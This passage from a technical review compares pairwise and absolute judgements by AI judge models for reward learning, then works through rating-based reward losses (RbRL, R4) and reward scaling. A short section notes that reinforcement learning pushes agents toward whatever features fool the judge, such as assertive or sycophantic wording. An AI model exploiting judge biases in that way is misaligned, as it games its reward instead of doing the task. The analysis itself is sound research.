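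Agreement also depends on what people were judging. Norman and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions. Excluding pairs that people called ties, it chose the same answer as people in 85% of pairs. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, it was right 96% of the time. Judging a robot task with a visible end state, such as an open drawer, is probably closer to JudgeBench than to MT-Bench.

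### Asking again, and asking in the other order

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judge the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's own majority verdict. This rate was zero for between a quarter and a third of the questions and above 20% for 28% of them. Part of the variation comes from the order of the two answers, which was random in each trial.

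The marks were also noisy. Repeated marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, while the average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The difference between two single marks has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so marking each answer once would often rank the pair in the opposite order from the long-run averages. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of strong, evenly matched answers, which are difficult for both formats.

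Lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A lower temperature makes a judge more repeatable but not more accurate.

Pairwise judgements can depend on the order in which the two segments appear, a position bias that cannot arise when a model scores one segment at a time. This bias persists in current models. In *FiRE* (2026), a benchmark of machine translation, more than 30% of English-to-Chinese judgements changed when the two candidates swapped places. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), models compared answers containing advertisements. Swapping the order changed 12% to 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 20% to 47% of Claude Opus 4.6's, depending on the criterion and on whether the advertisement had a label.

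These figures appear to conflict with those of Norman and colleagues, who found almost no position bias in Claude Opus 4.6 (0.4 percentage points). The tasks differ, and so do the measures. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first position's share of wins is from one half. If a judge wrongly favours the first position in 20 pairs and the second in another 20, the errors cancel and the measured bias is zero, although 40 verdicts depend on the order. A low average bias therefore does not guarantee that any particular label would stay the same if the order were swapped.

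Position bias also varies a lot between models and tasks. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs of text summaries on which Claude Haiku 4.5 answered inconsistently when the order was swapped. The model picked whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 inconsistent pairs and a much weaker position bias. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4 points for the same Haiku model on MT-Bench, so bias on one task is a poor guide to bias on another.

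Asking in both orders makes it possible to separate the preference from the bias. *AgentLens* (2026) did this for side-by-side reviews of coding agents' trajectories. Let s(A, B) be the judge's score with A shown first, positive if the first agent is better. Then

effect = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2 and order residual = [s(A, B) + s(B, A)] / 2.

If s(A, B) is 3 and s(B, A) is −1, both scores favour A, because a negative score favours the answer listed second. The effect is 2 in favour of A, and the residual of 1 is a bonus for being listed first. When a strong agent was paired with a weak one, all five of the benchmark's measures favoured the same agent in both orders.

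Pairwise judgments are generally more reliable when the two items differ a lot. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini kept its choice after the two texts swapped places in 96% of the pairs farthest apart in the teachers' ranking, but in only 66% of the closest pairs.

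They argue that errors on close pairs also do less harm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing the verdict on a pair with a true gap of Δ changes the log-likelihood by |Δ|, so an error matters much less at a gap of 0.1 than at a gap of 3. Gemma 3 4B chose consistently on only 22% of all pairs, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano, yet their rankings correlated almost equally well with the teachers' (0.68 and 0.69). Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, ranking quality had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs, but its correlation with consistency on all pairs was 0.56 and not statistically significant.

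This is less reassuring for an agent early in training. Brocai and Becker point out that items in a uniformly weak pool differ less in quality. When nearly every segment is a failure, nearly every pair is close in quality, and few pairs are far enough apart to support the ranking.

### Features that should not matter

The strongest case for judging one item at a time comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). They tested whether tone affects the judgments of four open-weight language models from 2024 when the instructions tell the models to assess something else.

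In their main experiment, each judge first chose the better of two existing answers to an MT-Bench question. Another model, o3-mini, then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, more prolix (longer and in denser language), or more sycophantic. The researchers instructed o3-mini to leave facts and figures alone and not to correct mistakes. The judge then assessed the pair again, and the researchers counted a flip if the rewritten loser now won. For comparisons, they combined the judge's probabilities from both orders of the answers to reduce position bias. For absolute scores, the judge rated each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7.

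About 35% of the pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of the absolute scores. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect. A second experiment used answers of equal quality that all followed three formatting rules a program could check. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| Judge | Flips, scores | Flips, pairs | Ties between equal answers, scores | Ties between equal answers, pairs |
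|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The judges could declare a tie in the comparisons but almost never did, even though both answers followed every rule. Larger models were no more resistant to distractors than smaller ones.

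Pairwise judgments are more exposed to differences in wording because, when two answers are equally good, only their wording differs, and putting them side by side makes that visible. Whole-number marks also often hide a small lead that a direct comparison would pick up. Suppose a judge adds a bonus of 0.5 for confident wording, and the better answer is ahead by 0.3. If the worse answer is rewritten to sound confident, it moves ahead by 0.2, and a judge that compares the two directly picks it every time. A judge that gives each answer a whole-number mark gives the worse answer a higher mark only about one time in five, and otherwise gives both the same mark.

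The same coarseness would hide a real improvement of 0.2 just as often, so absolute scores may be robust partly because they are insensitive. But insensitivity can't be the whole explanation. In a third experiment, Tripathi and colleagues made one answer break one, two or three of the formatting rules and then made that answer more assertive. Judges that compared the answers became much less accurate, particularly when only one or two rules were broken, while judges that scored them separately were about as accurate as before.

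Newer models are better in some respects. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), recent judges called two identical plain answers a tie every time, in both orders. Order effects appeared when one answer contained something that looked like citations. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict, below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they didn't deliberately lengthen the losing answers, so the 35% figure remains untested for the 2026 models.

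These results are compatible with the better human agreement in *TrustRoboReward*. In an ordinary sample of behaviour, an irrelevant feature appears in good and bad items alike, and many pairs differ so much in quality that a small bonus for the feature doesn't change which item wins, so comparisons can still agree well with people. Tripathi and colleagues tested the worst case, in which the loser always has the feature. They also used text, while *TrustRoboReward* used robot videos, and the judge models in the two studies differ in age.

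Reinforcement learning makes the worst case more likely because it rewards the agent for whatever wins. Tripathi and colleagues tried a simple version of this by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive. These models rose sharply when the leaderboard was based on pairwise comparisons, but the shifts were smaller when it was based on scores.

### When a judge contradicts its own marks

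A judge may score answer A above answer B and still pick B when it compares the two. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this conflict on about 10,800 pairs of written answers. The conflict ratio was 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama 3.2 3B. These figures also count pairs that got equal scores but had a winner when compared, and pairs that got different scores but tied when compared.

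Coarse scales cause many of these cases. On a five-point scale, two answers of noticeably different quality can both get a 4, even though the model prefers one when it compares them directly. Moving from a 5-point to a 100-point scale reduced the conflict.

Another remedy is to use the probabilities behind the mark. A language model does not produce a mark directly. It assigns a probability to every possible mark, and the usual procedure keeps one mark and throws the rest away. The expected score keeps more of this information:

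expected score = Σ k × P(k),

where P(k) is the probability of mark k, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the marks add up to 1.

Take two images of a drawer, on a scale where Bad is 0, Average is 1 and Good is 2. For a barely open drawer, a VLM might give these marks probabilities of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05. For one that is almost fully open, it might give 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30. Average is the most likely mark in both cases, so the ordinary ratings tie. The expected scores are

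0 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.75 and 0 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.30 = 1.25,

which puts the second drawer ahead by half a mark.

When Wang, Song and colleagues combined expected scores with a 100-point scale, the conflict ratio fell from 23% to 15% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o. Computing an expected score requires the model's probabilities, or enough repeated answers to estimate them. It adds little information when a model puts nearly all its probability on one mark. It also doesn't distinguish a judge that splits its probability equally between Bad and Good from one that is certain of Average.

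The *TrustJudge* method also did not remove outright reversals in the labels that GPT-5-mini produced for *TrustRoboReward*. About 20% of pairs, not counting ties, had marks in the opposite order from the comparison, and applying the method left that share at about 20%. Wang, Zhan and colleagues therefore edited the marks to fit the comparisons. Coarse marks explain ties, but they don't explain why a judge gives A a 4 and B a 2 and then picks B.

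Comparisons can also contradict each other. Wang, Song and colleagues looked at sets of five answers. They counted a set as inconsistent if it contained any three answers where A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, or where A tied with B and B with C but A and C did not tie. Llama 3.1 70B was inconsistent on 15% of sets and GPT-4o on 24%. Each set contains ten groups of three, so the rate per group is lower.

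Most of these cases came from ties, and some of the ties were artificial, because the usual procedure asks the model to compare each pair in both orders and records a tie if the two answers disagree. Wang, Song and colleagues instead added each response's probabilities from the two orders. If A has a probability of 0.60 and B has 0.30 in one order, and A has 0.45 and B has 0.50 in the other, the totals are 1.05 and 0.80, so A wins. This cut the share of inconsistent sets to 4% and 6%.

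Brocai and Becker's newer results suggest that many of the remaining cases are harmless. None of their judges produced a noticeable share of full circles. Inconsistent ties were common, occurring in 4% to 29% of groups of three, but they can be reasonable. A judge may not be able to tell a drawer open by 10 cm from one open by 12 cm, or 12 cm from 14 cm, but still see the difference between 10 cm and 14 cm.

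### Two equally poor trajectories

Luu and colleagues worry that a VLM will invent a difference between two equally bad trajectories, and two other studies offer some indirect support. Judges rarely declared ties in the experiments of Tripathi and colleagues, although those judges read text and both answers were good. Yagubyan also found near-equal scores behind many confident choices.

Some VLMs do use a tie option when they have one. *PRIMT* (2025) describes a VLM that gave an undecided answer when comparing two failed robot trajectories that looked alike in the video frames. A language model that read the arm's movements as coordinates could tell which attempt was closer to the intended task. So a tie may also mean that the judge lacks the information to see a real difference.

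The wording of the prompt matters here. *TrustRoboReward*'s prompt allows a tie only when the judge finds no meaningful difference, because ties give little information about order. *Robometer* (2026) asks its model to return A or B, but a separate instruction tells it to predict zero progress if the robot is not doing the task. *R2S-Eval* (2026) allows no ties. It ranks whole policies from many randomly paired videos, shown in random positions, so arbitrary choices between equal videos should mostly average out.

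Averaging also helps a reward model, but only if the differences the judge invents between equal failures are random. With enough random choices between two such failures, the best-fitting rewards are nearly equal. If the judge consistently favours some visible detail, such as an arm that hangs nearer the middle of the picture, the reward model learns to reward that detail. Rating each failure separately avoids the problem if the judge correctly rates both as Bad.

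### What the judgements cost

Rating N segments one at a time takes N calls to the model. Comparing every pair takes N(N−1)/2 calls, or twice as many if the judge sees each pair in both orders. For 10,000 segments, that is 10,000 calls for ratings and almost 50 million for comparisons, or almost 100 million in both orders.

In practice, a sample of the pairs is enough to train a reward model, so it is fairer to compare the compute needed to order two segments once. Rating both segments takes two calls with one segment each. Comparing them in both orders also takes two calls, but each call contains both segments, so the judge processes twice as much video. Long written reasoning before each answer and repeated trials add compute in both formats. In Yagubyan's tests, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the verdict of 50 trials with 95% probability. On the less stable half of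 the questions, even 50 were not enough.

Judging a whole group of answers in one call keeps the number of calls from growing with the number of pairs. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, note that pairwise evaluation takes a lot of computation when there are many candidates, especially if the judge reasons before each verdict. They trained a language model to read all the candidate answers together and return a score for each, along with a ranking. However, each prompt becomes longer, and the judge still sees the candidates side by side, as in pairwise judging.

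## How are ratings of trajectories turned into a reward function?

A teacher gives one rating to a whole trajectory segment, but a reward model assigns a reward to each state-action pair. Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL), the method of White and colleagues, links the two using boundaries between rating classes, which it estimates from the data.

### The RbRL calculation

The calculation starts from the return that the reward model predicts for each rated segment. For a segment σ of T steps, this is

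R(σ) = r(s₁, a₁) + γ r(s₂, a₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹ r(s_T, a_T),

where r is the reward model, s and a are the states and actions, and γ is the discount factor. Luu and colleagues use the plain sum, which is the case γ = 1. The mark applies to the sum, so it gives no direct information about which step was good or bad. The model can only infer this from many segments that have some kinds of steps in common.

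The program then rescales the returns so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

x(σ) = [R(σ) − R_min] / [R_max − R_min].

White and colleagues take the smallest and largest return from all the rated segments, while Luu and colleagues take them from the current training batch, the small part of the dataset used for one update.

Next come the class boundaries. With n rating classes, the lowest boundary B₀ is 0 and the highest, Bₙ, is 1. To place a boundary Bᵢ between them, the program sorts the rescaled returns from lowest to highest and counts the segments that the teacher marked below i. If there are m of them, the boundary lies halfway between the m-th and the next return:

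Bᵢ = [x₍ₘ₎ + x₍ₘ₊₁₎] / 2.

Exactly m returns then lie below Bᵢ (unless there are ties), so each predicted class has as many members as the teacher's class. The class for a mark the teacher never used has zero width. The rule matches only the sizes of the classes, so a segment that the teacher called bad may still have a return in the "good" interval. Training on the loss has to correct such mismatches.

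The probability that the teacher gives segment σ the mark i depends on where its rescaled return x lies relative to the boundaries:

Q(i) = exp[−k(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁)] / Σⱼ exp[−k(x − Bⱼ)(x − Bⱼ₊₁)].

The product (x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative when the return x lies between the two boundaries and positive when it lies outside them. The class whose interval contains x therefore gets the highest probability. The experimenter chooses the constant k, which controls how much higher that probability is than the others.

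The loss is the cross-entropy over all the rated segments,

loss = −Σ_σ Σᵢ μ_σ(i) log Q_σ(i),

where μ_σ(i) is 1 for the mark that the teacher gave and 0 for every other mark. Once the reward model has been fitted, the agent trains on its raw output r(s, a) at every step. The boundaries and classes play no further part.

### Ten rated segments

Suppose a teacher has marked ten segments of the drawer task, six of them bad, three ok and one good. The rescaled returns, in order, are 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 1. The first boundary lies between the sixth and seventh returns, at (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.4, and the second between the ninth and tenth, at (0.7 + 1)/2 = 0.85. The table shows the class probabilities for the segment with a return of 0.5.

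| Class | Interval | −(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁) | Probability, k = 1 | Probability, k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.4 | −0.050 | 33.7% | 7.2% |
| Ok | 0.4 to 0.85 | 0.035 | 36.6% | 92.6% |
| Good | 0.85 to 1 | −0.175 | 29.7% | 0.2% |

With k = 1 the prediction is nearly uniform, and with k = 30 it is close to certain. White and colleagues describe k as a model of how noisy the teacher's marks are. Choosing a low k means assuming that the teacher often gives a mark that doesn't fit the return, so such a mark raises the loss only slightly. With k = 1, the loss for this segment would be 1.21 if the teacher marked it good and 1.00 if the teacher marked it ok. With k = 30, the two losses would be 6.38 and 0.08.

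At k = 1, the model cannot assign a high probability to any rating, because rescaled returns always lie between 0 and 1. Even the segment with a return of 1 has only a 41% probability of being good.

Researchers disagree on the best value of k. White and colleagues illustrate the formula with k = 30, while Luu and colleagues write it without k, which is the same as k = 1. In *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tried five values from 0.1 to 10 on three simulated walking and running tasks, each with two and six classes. A value of 1 gave the highest reward in four of the six settings, but the differences were often small. On the Walker task with six classes, the average reward only varied from 912 to 931. The experiments used Adam and a variant of it, which largely cancel out the overall size of the gradients. This probably helps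 to explain why such a flat loss can still train a reward model.

With only two classes, the formula reduces to something familiar:

Q(good) = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(x − B₁))].

This is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, with a boundary in place of the second segment. A two-class rating in RbRL therefore works like a comparison between the segment and a threshold. The program moves this threshold whenever the returns or the class sizes change. With more than two classes, the odds between two neighbouring classes follow the same curve, with a steepness of k times their combined width.

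### What remains of the absolute mark

Multiplying all ten returns by 50 and subtracting 200 makes them run from −200 to −150, but the rescaled returns, boundaries, probabilities and loss stay the same. The same holds when R is replaced by aR + b for any positive a, because b cancels in both differences in the rescaling formula and a cancels in the ratio.

The loss therefore determines neither the zero point of the returns nor their unit. The Bradley–Terry loss also does not change when the same constant is added to every return, but it does change when the returns are rescaled. The rating-based method fixes less of the scale than the comparison-based one, even though ratings are absolute, because the ratings are never compared directly with the raw returns.

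The marks affect the calculation by determining which segments belong together and how many each class contains. Suppose a stricter teacher marks eight of the ten segments bad, one ok and one good. The first boundary moves from 0.4 to 0.65, which puts the segments with returns of 0.5 and 0.6 in the bad interval. Training will push their returns down, so the stricter standard changes the shape of the reward.

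However, the rescaling loses the level of the standard. If a teacher marks all ten segments bad, one of them still gets a 1, and if the teacher marks all ten good, one still gets a 0. The boundary for "good" also depends on the segments collected so far, rather than being a fixed amount of reward.

Batches make the boundaries even less stable. If a batch omits the one good segment, the largest remaining return is 0.7, so the segment at 0.5 moves to 0.71 and the first boundary moves from 0.4 to 0.57. When most of the ratings are the same, batches often contain only one class and so have no boundary to learn from.

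### How the loss treats segments within a class

White and colleagues state that a class is most probable when the return lies at the midpoint of its interval. The formula doesn't quite have this property. Multiplying out the product gives x² − (Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)x + BᵢBᵢ₊₁, and since the term x² is the same for every class, it cancels. What remains is

Q(i) proportional to exp{k[(Bᵢ + Bᵢ₊₁)x − BᵢBᵢ₊₁]}.

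The coefficient of x grows from one class to the next, so the probability of the lowest class is greatest at a return of 0 and that of the highest class at 1. Only the middle classes peak inside the range, and only roughly at the midpoints of their intervals. In the example, the interval for "ok" has its midpoint at 0.625. With the same boundaries, the probability of "ok" peaks at 0.59 for k = 30 and at 0.83 for k = 1.

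RbRL can therefore be criticized for squeezing returns together within each class. Suppose the teacher rates both a closed drawer and a barely open one as bad. The loss falls if the reward model gives both the lowest return, even though an agent needs the difference between them to make its first progress. White and colleagues acknowledge that RbRL doesn't try to distinguish segments with the same rating, so its reward may be less refined than one learned from comparisons.

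The strength of the squeeze depends on k. With k = 30, a bad segment at 0.2 already has a 99.4% probability of being bad, so moving it to 0 gains almost nothing. With k = 1, moving it from 0.2 to 0 raises the probability from 41% to 47%, so the pull continues all the way to 0.

Rose and colleagues tested a formula based on the distance to the class midpoint, with −k(x − midpoint)² in the exponent. The original exponent equals this one plus k/4 times the squared width of the class, so the two formulas give the same probabilities when all the classes are equally wide. When the widths differ, the new formula shifts probability towards the narrower classes. In the example, it would make "good" the most probable mark from a return of 0.775 upwards instead of 0.85, which breaks the rule that predicted and actual class sizes should match. With each formula at its best value of k, the original led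 to higher reward in four of the six settings.

A second objection is that cross-entropy ignores the order of the classes. In *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, Wu, White and colleagues (2025) argue that it treats every wrong class alike, although a rating of 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This is true of cross-entropy in general, because the loss depends only on the probability given to the teacher's mark. But order does affect the loss in RbRL, which computes all its probabilities from one return on a line where the classes lie in order. For the segment with a return of 1 and k = 30, the loss is 2.8 if the mark is ok and 18.1 if it is bad. The order matters only through the intervals, so how much worse it is to be wrong by two classes than by one depends on their widths.

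### Fitting ranks instead of classes

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, propose a method that uses the order directly. They call it Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4) and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. The program draws one trajectory from each rating class and computes its predicted return. It then ranks the returns from 0 for the lowest to n − 1 for the highest. Since there is one trajectory from each class, a correct reward model would make every rank equal to the trajectory's rating. The loss is the average squared difference:

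loss = (1/n) Σᵢ [rank(τᵢ) − rating(τᵢ)]².

In an example from Kharyal and colleagues, three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The second rank is right and the other two are off by one, so the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. A single draw gives a biased gradient, so they use 64 draws for every update.

R4 has no class boundaries, which Kharyal and colleagues count as one fewer hyperparameter. This overstates the advantage, because RbRL computes its boundaries from the data and R4 adds a new setting of its own. An exact rank stays constant until one return overtakes another, then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. R4 therefore uses a smooth substitute from *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020).

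Their method divides the returns by a smoothing strength and then finds the nearest point in the set of all possible rankings and weighted averages of rankings. The resulting soft ranks never reverse the order of the returns, and in the standard version they add up to the same total as exact ranks. With a smoothing strength of 1, if trajectories rated bad, ok and good have returns of 1.2, 1.0 and 3.5, their soft ranks are 0.6, 0.4 and 2. The good trajectory's return is far enough from the others that it gets its exact rank, but the other two fall between exact ranks. The loss is 0.24, and its gradient lowers the return of the bad trajectory and raises that of the ok one.

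Blondel and colleagues also prove that soft ranks become exact once neighbouring returns differ by at least the smoothing strength. This works well for trajectories in the right order, because training pushes their returns apart only until the gaps reach that size. But when trajectories are in the wrong order, gaps that large can prevent training from correcting them. If the bad trajectory above had a return of 2.2 instead of 1.2, the soft ranks would be exactly 1, 0 and 2. The loss would be 0.67, as in the example from Kharyal and colleagues, but the gradient would be zero, so the mistake would remain. Other draws can still correct it if they combine these trajectories with ones whose returns are closer, and a penalty on large rewards also helps to keep returns close. In tests on one task, balancing a double pendulum, 83% of runs with smoothing strengths between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful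 policy, so training can evidently succeed despite this problem.

R4's loss also has a forerunner in the 2020 paper. Blondel and colleagues trained models to predict full rankings by minimising the squared difference between the predicted and true rankings, which is the same as maximising Spearman's rank correlation. Adding the soft ranks improved the correlation on 15 of 21 datasets and reduced it on two. R4 applies the idea to ratings by drawing one trajectory per class, which avoids ties.

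### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues prove a theorem about R4 under three assumptions:

1. The teacher has a fixed reward function and sorts trajectories into classes by their return, without errors.
2. The reward model is flexible enough to represent that function.
3. The ranking step gives exact ranks.

Under these assumptions, a reward function minimises the R4 loss if and only if it gives every trajectory a higher return than every trajectory in a lower class. Kharyal and colleagues call the set of solutions complete because it contains every such function, including the teacher's own, and minimal because it contains no others.

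If a reward function orders the classes correctly, the trajectories in any draw of one per class have ranks 0, 1, …, n − 1, which equal their ratings, so the loss is zero. If the function puts two trajectories from different classes in the wrong order, some draw contains both. The ranks in that draw cannot all equal the ratings, so the loss is above zero.

The third assumption conflicts with how R4 trains, since exact ranks provide no gradient. A second theorem therefore allows each soft rank to be off by up to ε, as long as

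ε < (√(2n) − 2) / (n − 2).

This permits an error ε of up to about 0.45 with three classes and 0.31 with ten. Below that limit, any reward function with a loss of at most ε² puts the classes in the right order, because even the least harmful mistake, swapping two neighbouring classes, has a loss of at least 2(1 − ε)²/n, which is greater than ε².

The guarantee is weaker than the word "minimal" suggests. A loss that counted wrongly ordered pairs from different classes would have the same solutions, so the guarantee is not specific to squared error on ranks. The set of solutions is also very large, and includes functions that reverse the order of trajectories within a class and functions that give even the best trajectories a negative return. R4 treats ratings as a ranking with ties, and under the exact-rank assumption its solutions do not depend on class sizes or on how far apart the classes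 are. The solution the program finds depends on the network, the smoothing strength and the penalty on large rewards.

### Does the counterexample to RbRL hold?

Kharyal and colleagues also argue that RbRL can rule out the teacher's true reward function. In their counterexample, the true function gives every trajectory in a class the same return, slightly above the midpoint of the class interval. They argue that the RbRL loss is lower at other points in the interval, such as the midpoint, so the true function cannot minimize the loss.

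RbRL recomputes the boundaries from the returns, but they are fixed in the argument. If three equally wide classes have returns at their midpoints, 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the same small amount is added to all three, rescaling removes it and the returns become 0, 0.5 and 1. The new boundaries are 0.25 and 0.75, so the "ok" return is in the middle of its interval. The loss is the same as without the added amount, so this counterexample fails.

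But its conclusion does hold in other cases. Suppose the three classes are equally large and the true returns, after rescaling, are 0 for every bad trajectory, 0.2 for every ok one and 1 for every good one. The recomputed boundaries are then 0.1 and 0.6. With k = 30, the true returns give an average loss of 0.102 per trajectory, while a reward function that wrongly spaces the classes evenly, at 0, 0.5 and 1, gives only 0.005.

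Differences in return within a class lead to the same result. Suppose nine trajectories have true returns spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the teacher marks the lowest three bad, the next three ok and the top three good. The true reward function has an average loss of 0.118 with k = 30, again far more than the loss of a function that gives all trajectories in a class the same return. RbRL can therefore exclude the true reward function even when the ratings contain no errors and the boundaries are set from the data. R4 allows the true function in both cases, along with every other function that keeps the classes in order.

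With k = 1, the spacing example gives a different result. The average loss is 0.882 for even spacing, 0.876 for the true returns, and 0.865 when bad and ok trajectories both have a return of 0, so fully minimising the loss would merge two of the teacher's classes. These differences are tiny, and they only affect training if gradients pass through the boundaries as well as the returns, but they are another sign that a low loss in RbRL need not mean a faithful reward.

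### R4 and RbRL in experiments

Kharyal and colleagues first compared the two losses on a fixed dataset, keeping everything else equal. They trained an agent on the environment's reward with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and stored its trajectories. A program rated each trajectory by the range in which its true return fell, and they sampled the same number of trajectories from each rating class. They fitted a reward model to these ratings, trained a new agent on the learned reward, and measured its performance by the environment's reward. They repeated this with five random seeds.

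| Task | Classes | Final return, R4 | Final return, RbRL | p, final return | p, area under learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (arm reaches a target) | 4 | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | 4 | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.31 | 0.002 |
| Half Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 6 | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

The area under the learning curve is larger when an agent learns faster. R4 had the better average on both measures in all three tasks, but in each task only one of the two differences was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. With five runs per method and two tests per task, the result for Reacher is borderline. The ratings were free of errors and evenly spread over the classes, as the theory behind R4 assumes.

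The experiment with human raters is a harder test. Eight people took part, most with a background in computing. Seven rated clips of Reacher and six rated clips of Hopper, a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. They received guidance on what counts as good behaviour, but each chose their own rating scale and could extend it if a clip was worse than any before. They could also skip clips. They used between 4 and 12 rating classes. People often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns, and some used a particular rating only once.

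For each person, Kharyal and colleagues trained five reward models on 100 ratings, then trained a separate agent on each model. On Reacher, the average final return was −27.65 with R4 and −44.62 with RbRL (p = 0.005). On Hopper, it was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with RbRL (p = 0.006). Agents also learned faster with R4 on both tasks. On Reacher, human ratings led to only slightly worse results than simulated ones.

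These differences are large, and they are better evidence than the simulated results because the ratings were messier. But the ranking loss may not be the only cause. Drawing one trajectory from each class also balances the data, which matters more when people use some marks rarely, so balancing may explain part of the advantage in the human experiment. It cannot explain the advantage in the simulated experiment, where the classes were already equally large.

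The clips also came from agents that had trained on the environment's reward, so there was good behaviour to rate. An agent that learns from scratch doesn't behave well at first. Kharyal and colleagues also tested that situation, using simulated feedback to compare R4 with methods that learn from preferences.

In a standard survey after the task, participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. This suggests that rating clips is easy, but not that it is easier than comparing them, because participants never made comparisons.

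### Adding a regression target

Wu and colleagues keep the RbRL loss and add a second one that treats the rating as a quantity. They convert the mark y of a segment into a target return,

target = log(1 + α Σₜ y),

where the sum counts the mark once for every step of the segment, and α is 0.5 in their experiments. The regression loss is the squared difference between this target and the raw predicted return. They chose the logarithm to compress large values and keep training stable when the early ratings are mostly low.

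For a segment of 50 steps, this formula turns marks of 0, 1 and 2 into targets of 0, 3.26 and 3.93. The formula, rather than the teacher, makes the step from bad to ok nearly five times as large as the step from ok to good. The combined loss, unlike the RbRL loss alone, changes when all the returns are shifted or stretched, because a segment with the lowest mark should now have a return of 0. This gives the reward a zero point and a unit, both chosen by the experimenter.

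To balance the two losses, Wu and colleagues give each a weight that the program learns:

loss = L_class / (2λ₁²) + log λ₁ + L_reg / (2λ₂²) + log λ₂.

A small λ gives its loss more weight. The logarithms stop the program from making both λ's huge, which would reduce the total loss without improving any predictions. For a given L, the best λ² is L, so each loss ends up with a weight inversely proportional to its current size. Wu and colleagues interpret the weights as the model's confidence in each kind of prediction. The weights also prevent one loss from dominating just because its numbers are larger.

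They tested the method on six simulated control tasks with two to six rating classes. For each configuration, a program generated 2,000 ratings early in training, and they repeated every configuration ten times. The combined loss consistently led to higher returns than RbRL. With a suitable number of classes, agents trained with it also outperformed agents trained on the environment's own reward, though choosing the best number of classes after seeing the results favours the new method. Equal fixed weights or the regression loss alone did slightly better in a few settings on Cartpole-balance and Walker.

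## What sets the scale of the learned reward, and when does it matter?

Fitting a reward to judgements only partly determines its scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of the reward gaps depends on how consistent the teacher's answers are, but the zero point is not fixed. White and colleagues rescale returns to run from 0 to 1, but only inside the loss, so the raw rewards that the agent receives can have any zero point and any unit. The network's starting weights, the optimiser and any rescaling the experimenter adds determine the rest. Some of these differences don't change the best policy, but others can reverse it.

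### Multiplying every reward by the same number

In plain reinforcement learning, multiplying all rewards by a positive number c multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the ranking of policies, including which one is best, stays the same.

Many algorithms maximise more than the reward, however. Some add an entropy bonus, which pays the agent for keeping its choices random so that it explores. In language-model training, experimenters usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, typically the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. Multiplying the rewards by c then gives

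E[c·r] − λ·KL = c · (E[r] − (λ/c)·KL),

which has the same best policy as leaving the rewards alone and dividing λ by c. The same algebra holds for an entropy bonus.

Suppose opening a drawer has a reward of 1, leaving it closed has a reward of 0, and the reference policy does each half the time. The best policy under the penalty gives each option a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/λ). With λ = 1, the agent opens the drawer 73% of the time. Multiplying the rewards by 5 raises this to 99.3%, and dividing the original rewards by 10 lowers it to 52.5%, even though the teacher's opinion of the two options hasn't changed.

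This can happen by accident with comparisons, because a more consistent teacher produces larger fitted gaps. If one teacher's answers give a gap of 1 and another's give a gap of 2, then with the same λ the second teacher's agent behaves as if the penalty were half as strong. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which describes the DreamerV3 agent, similarly notes that the right coefficient for the entropy bonus depends on how large and how frequent the rewards are.

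### Adding a constant to every step

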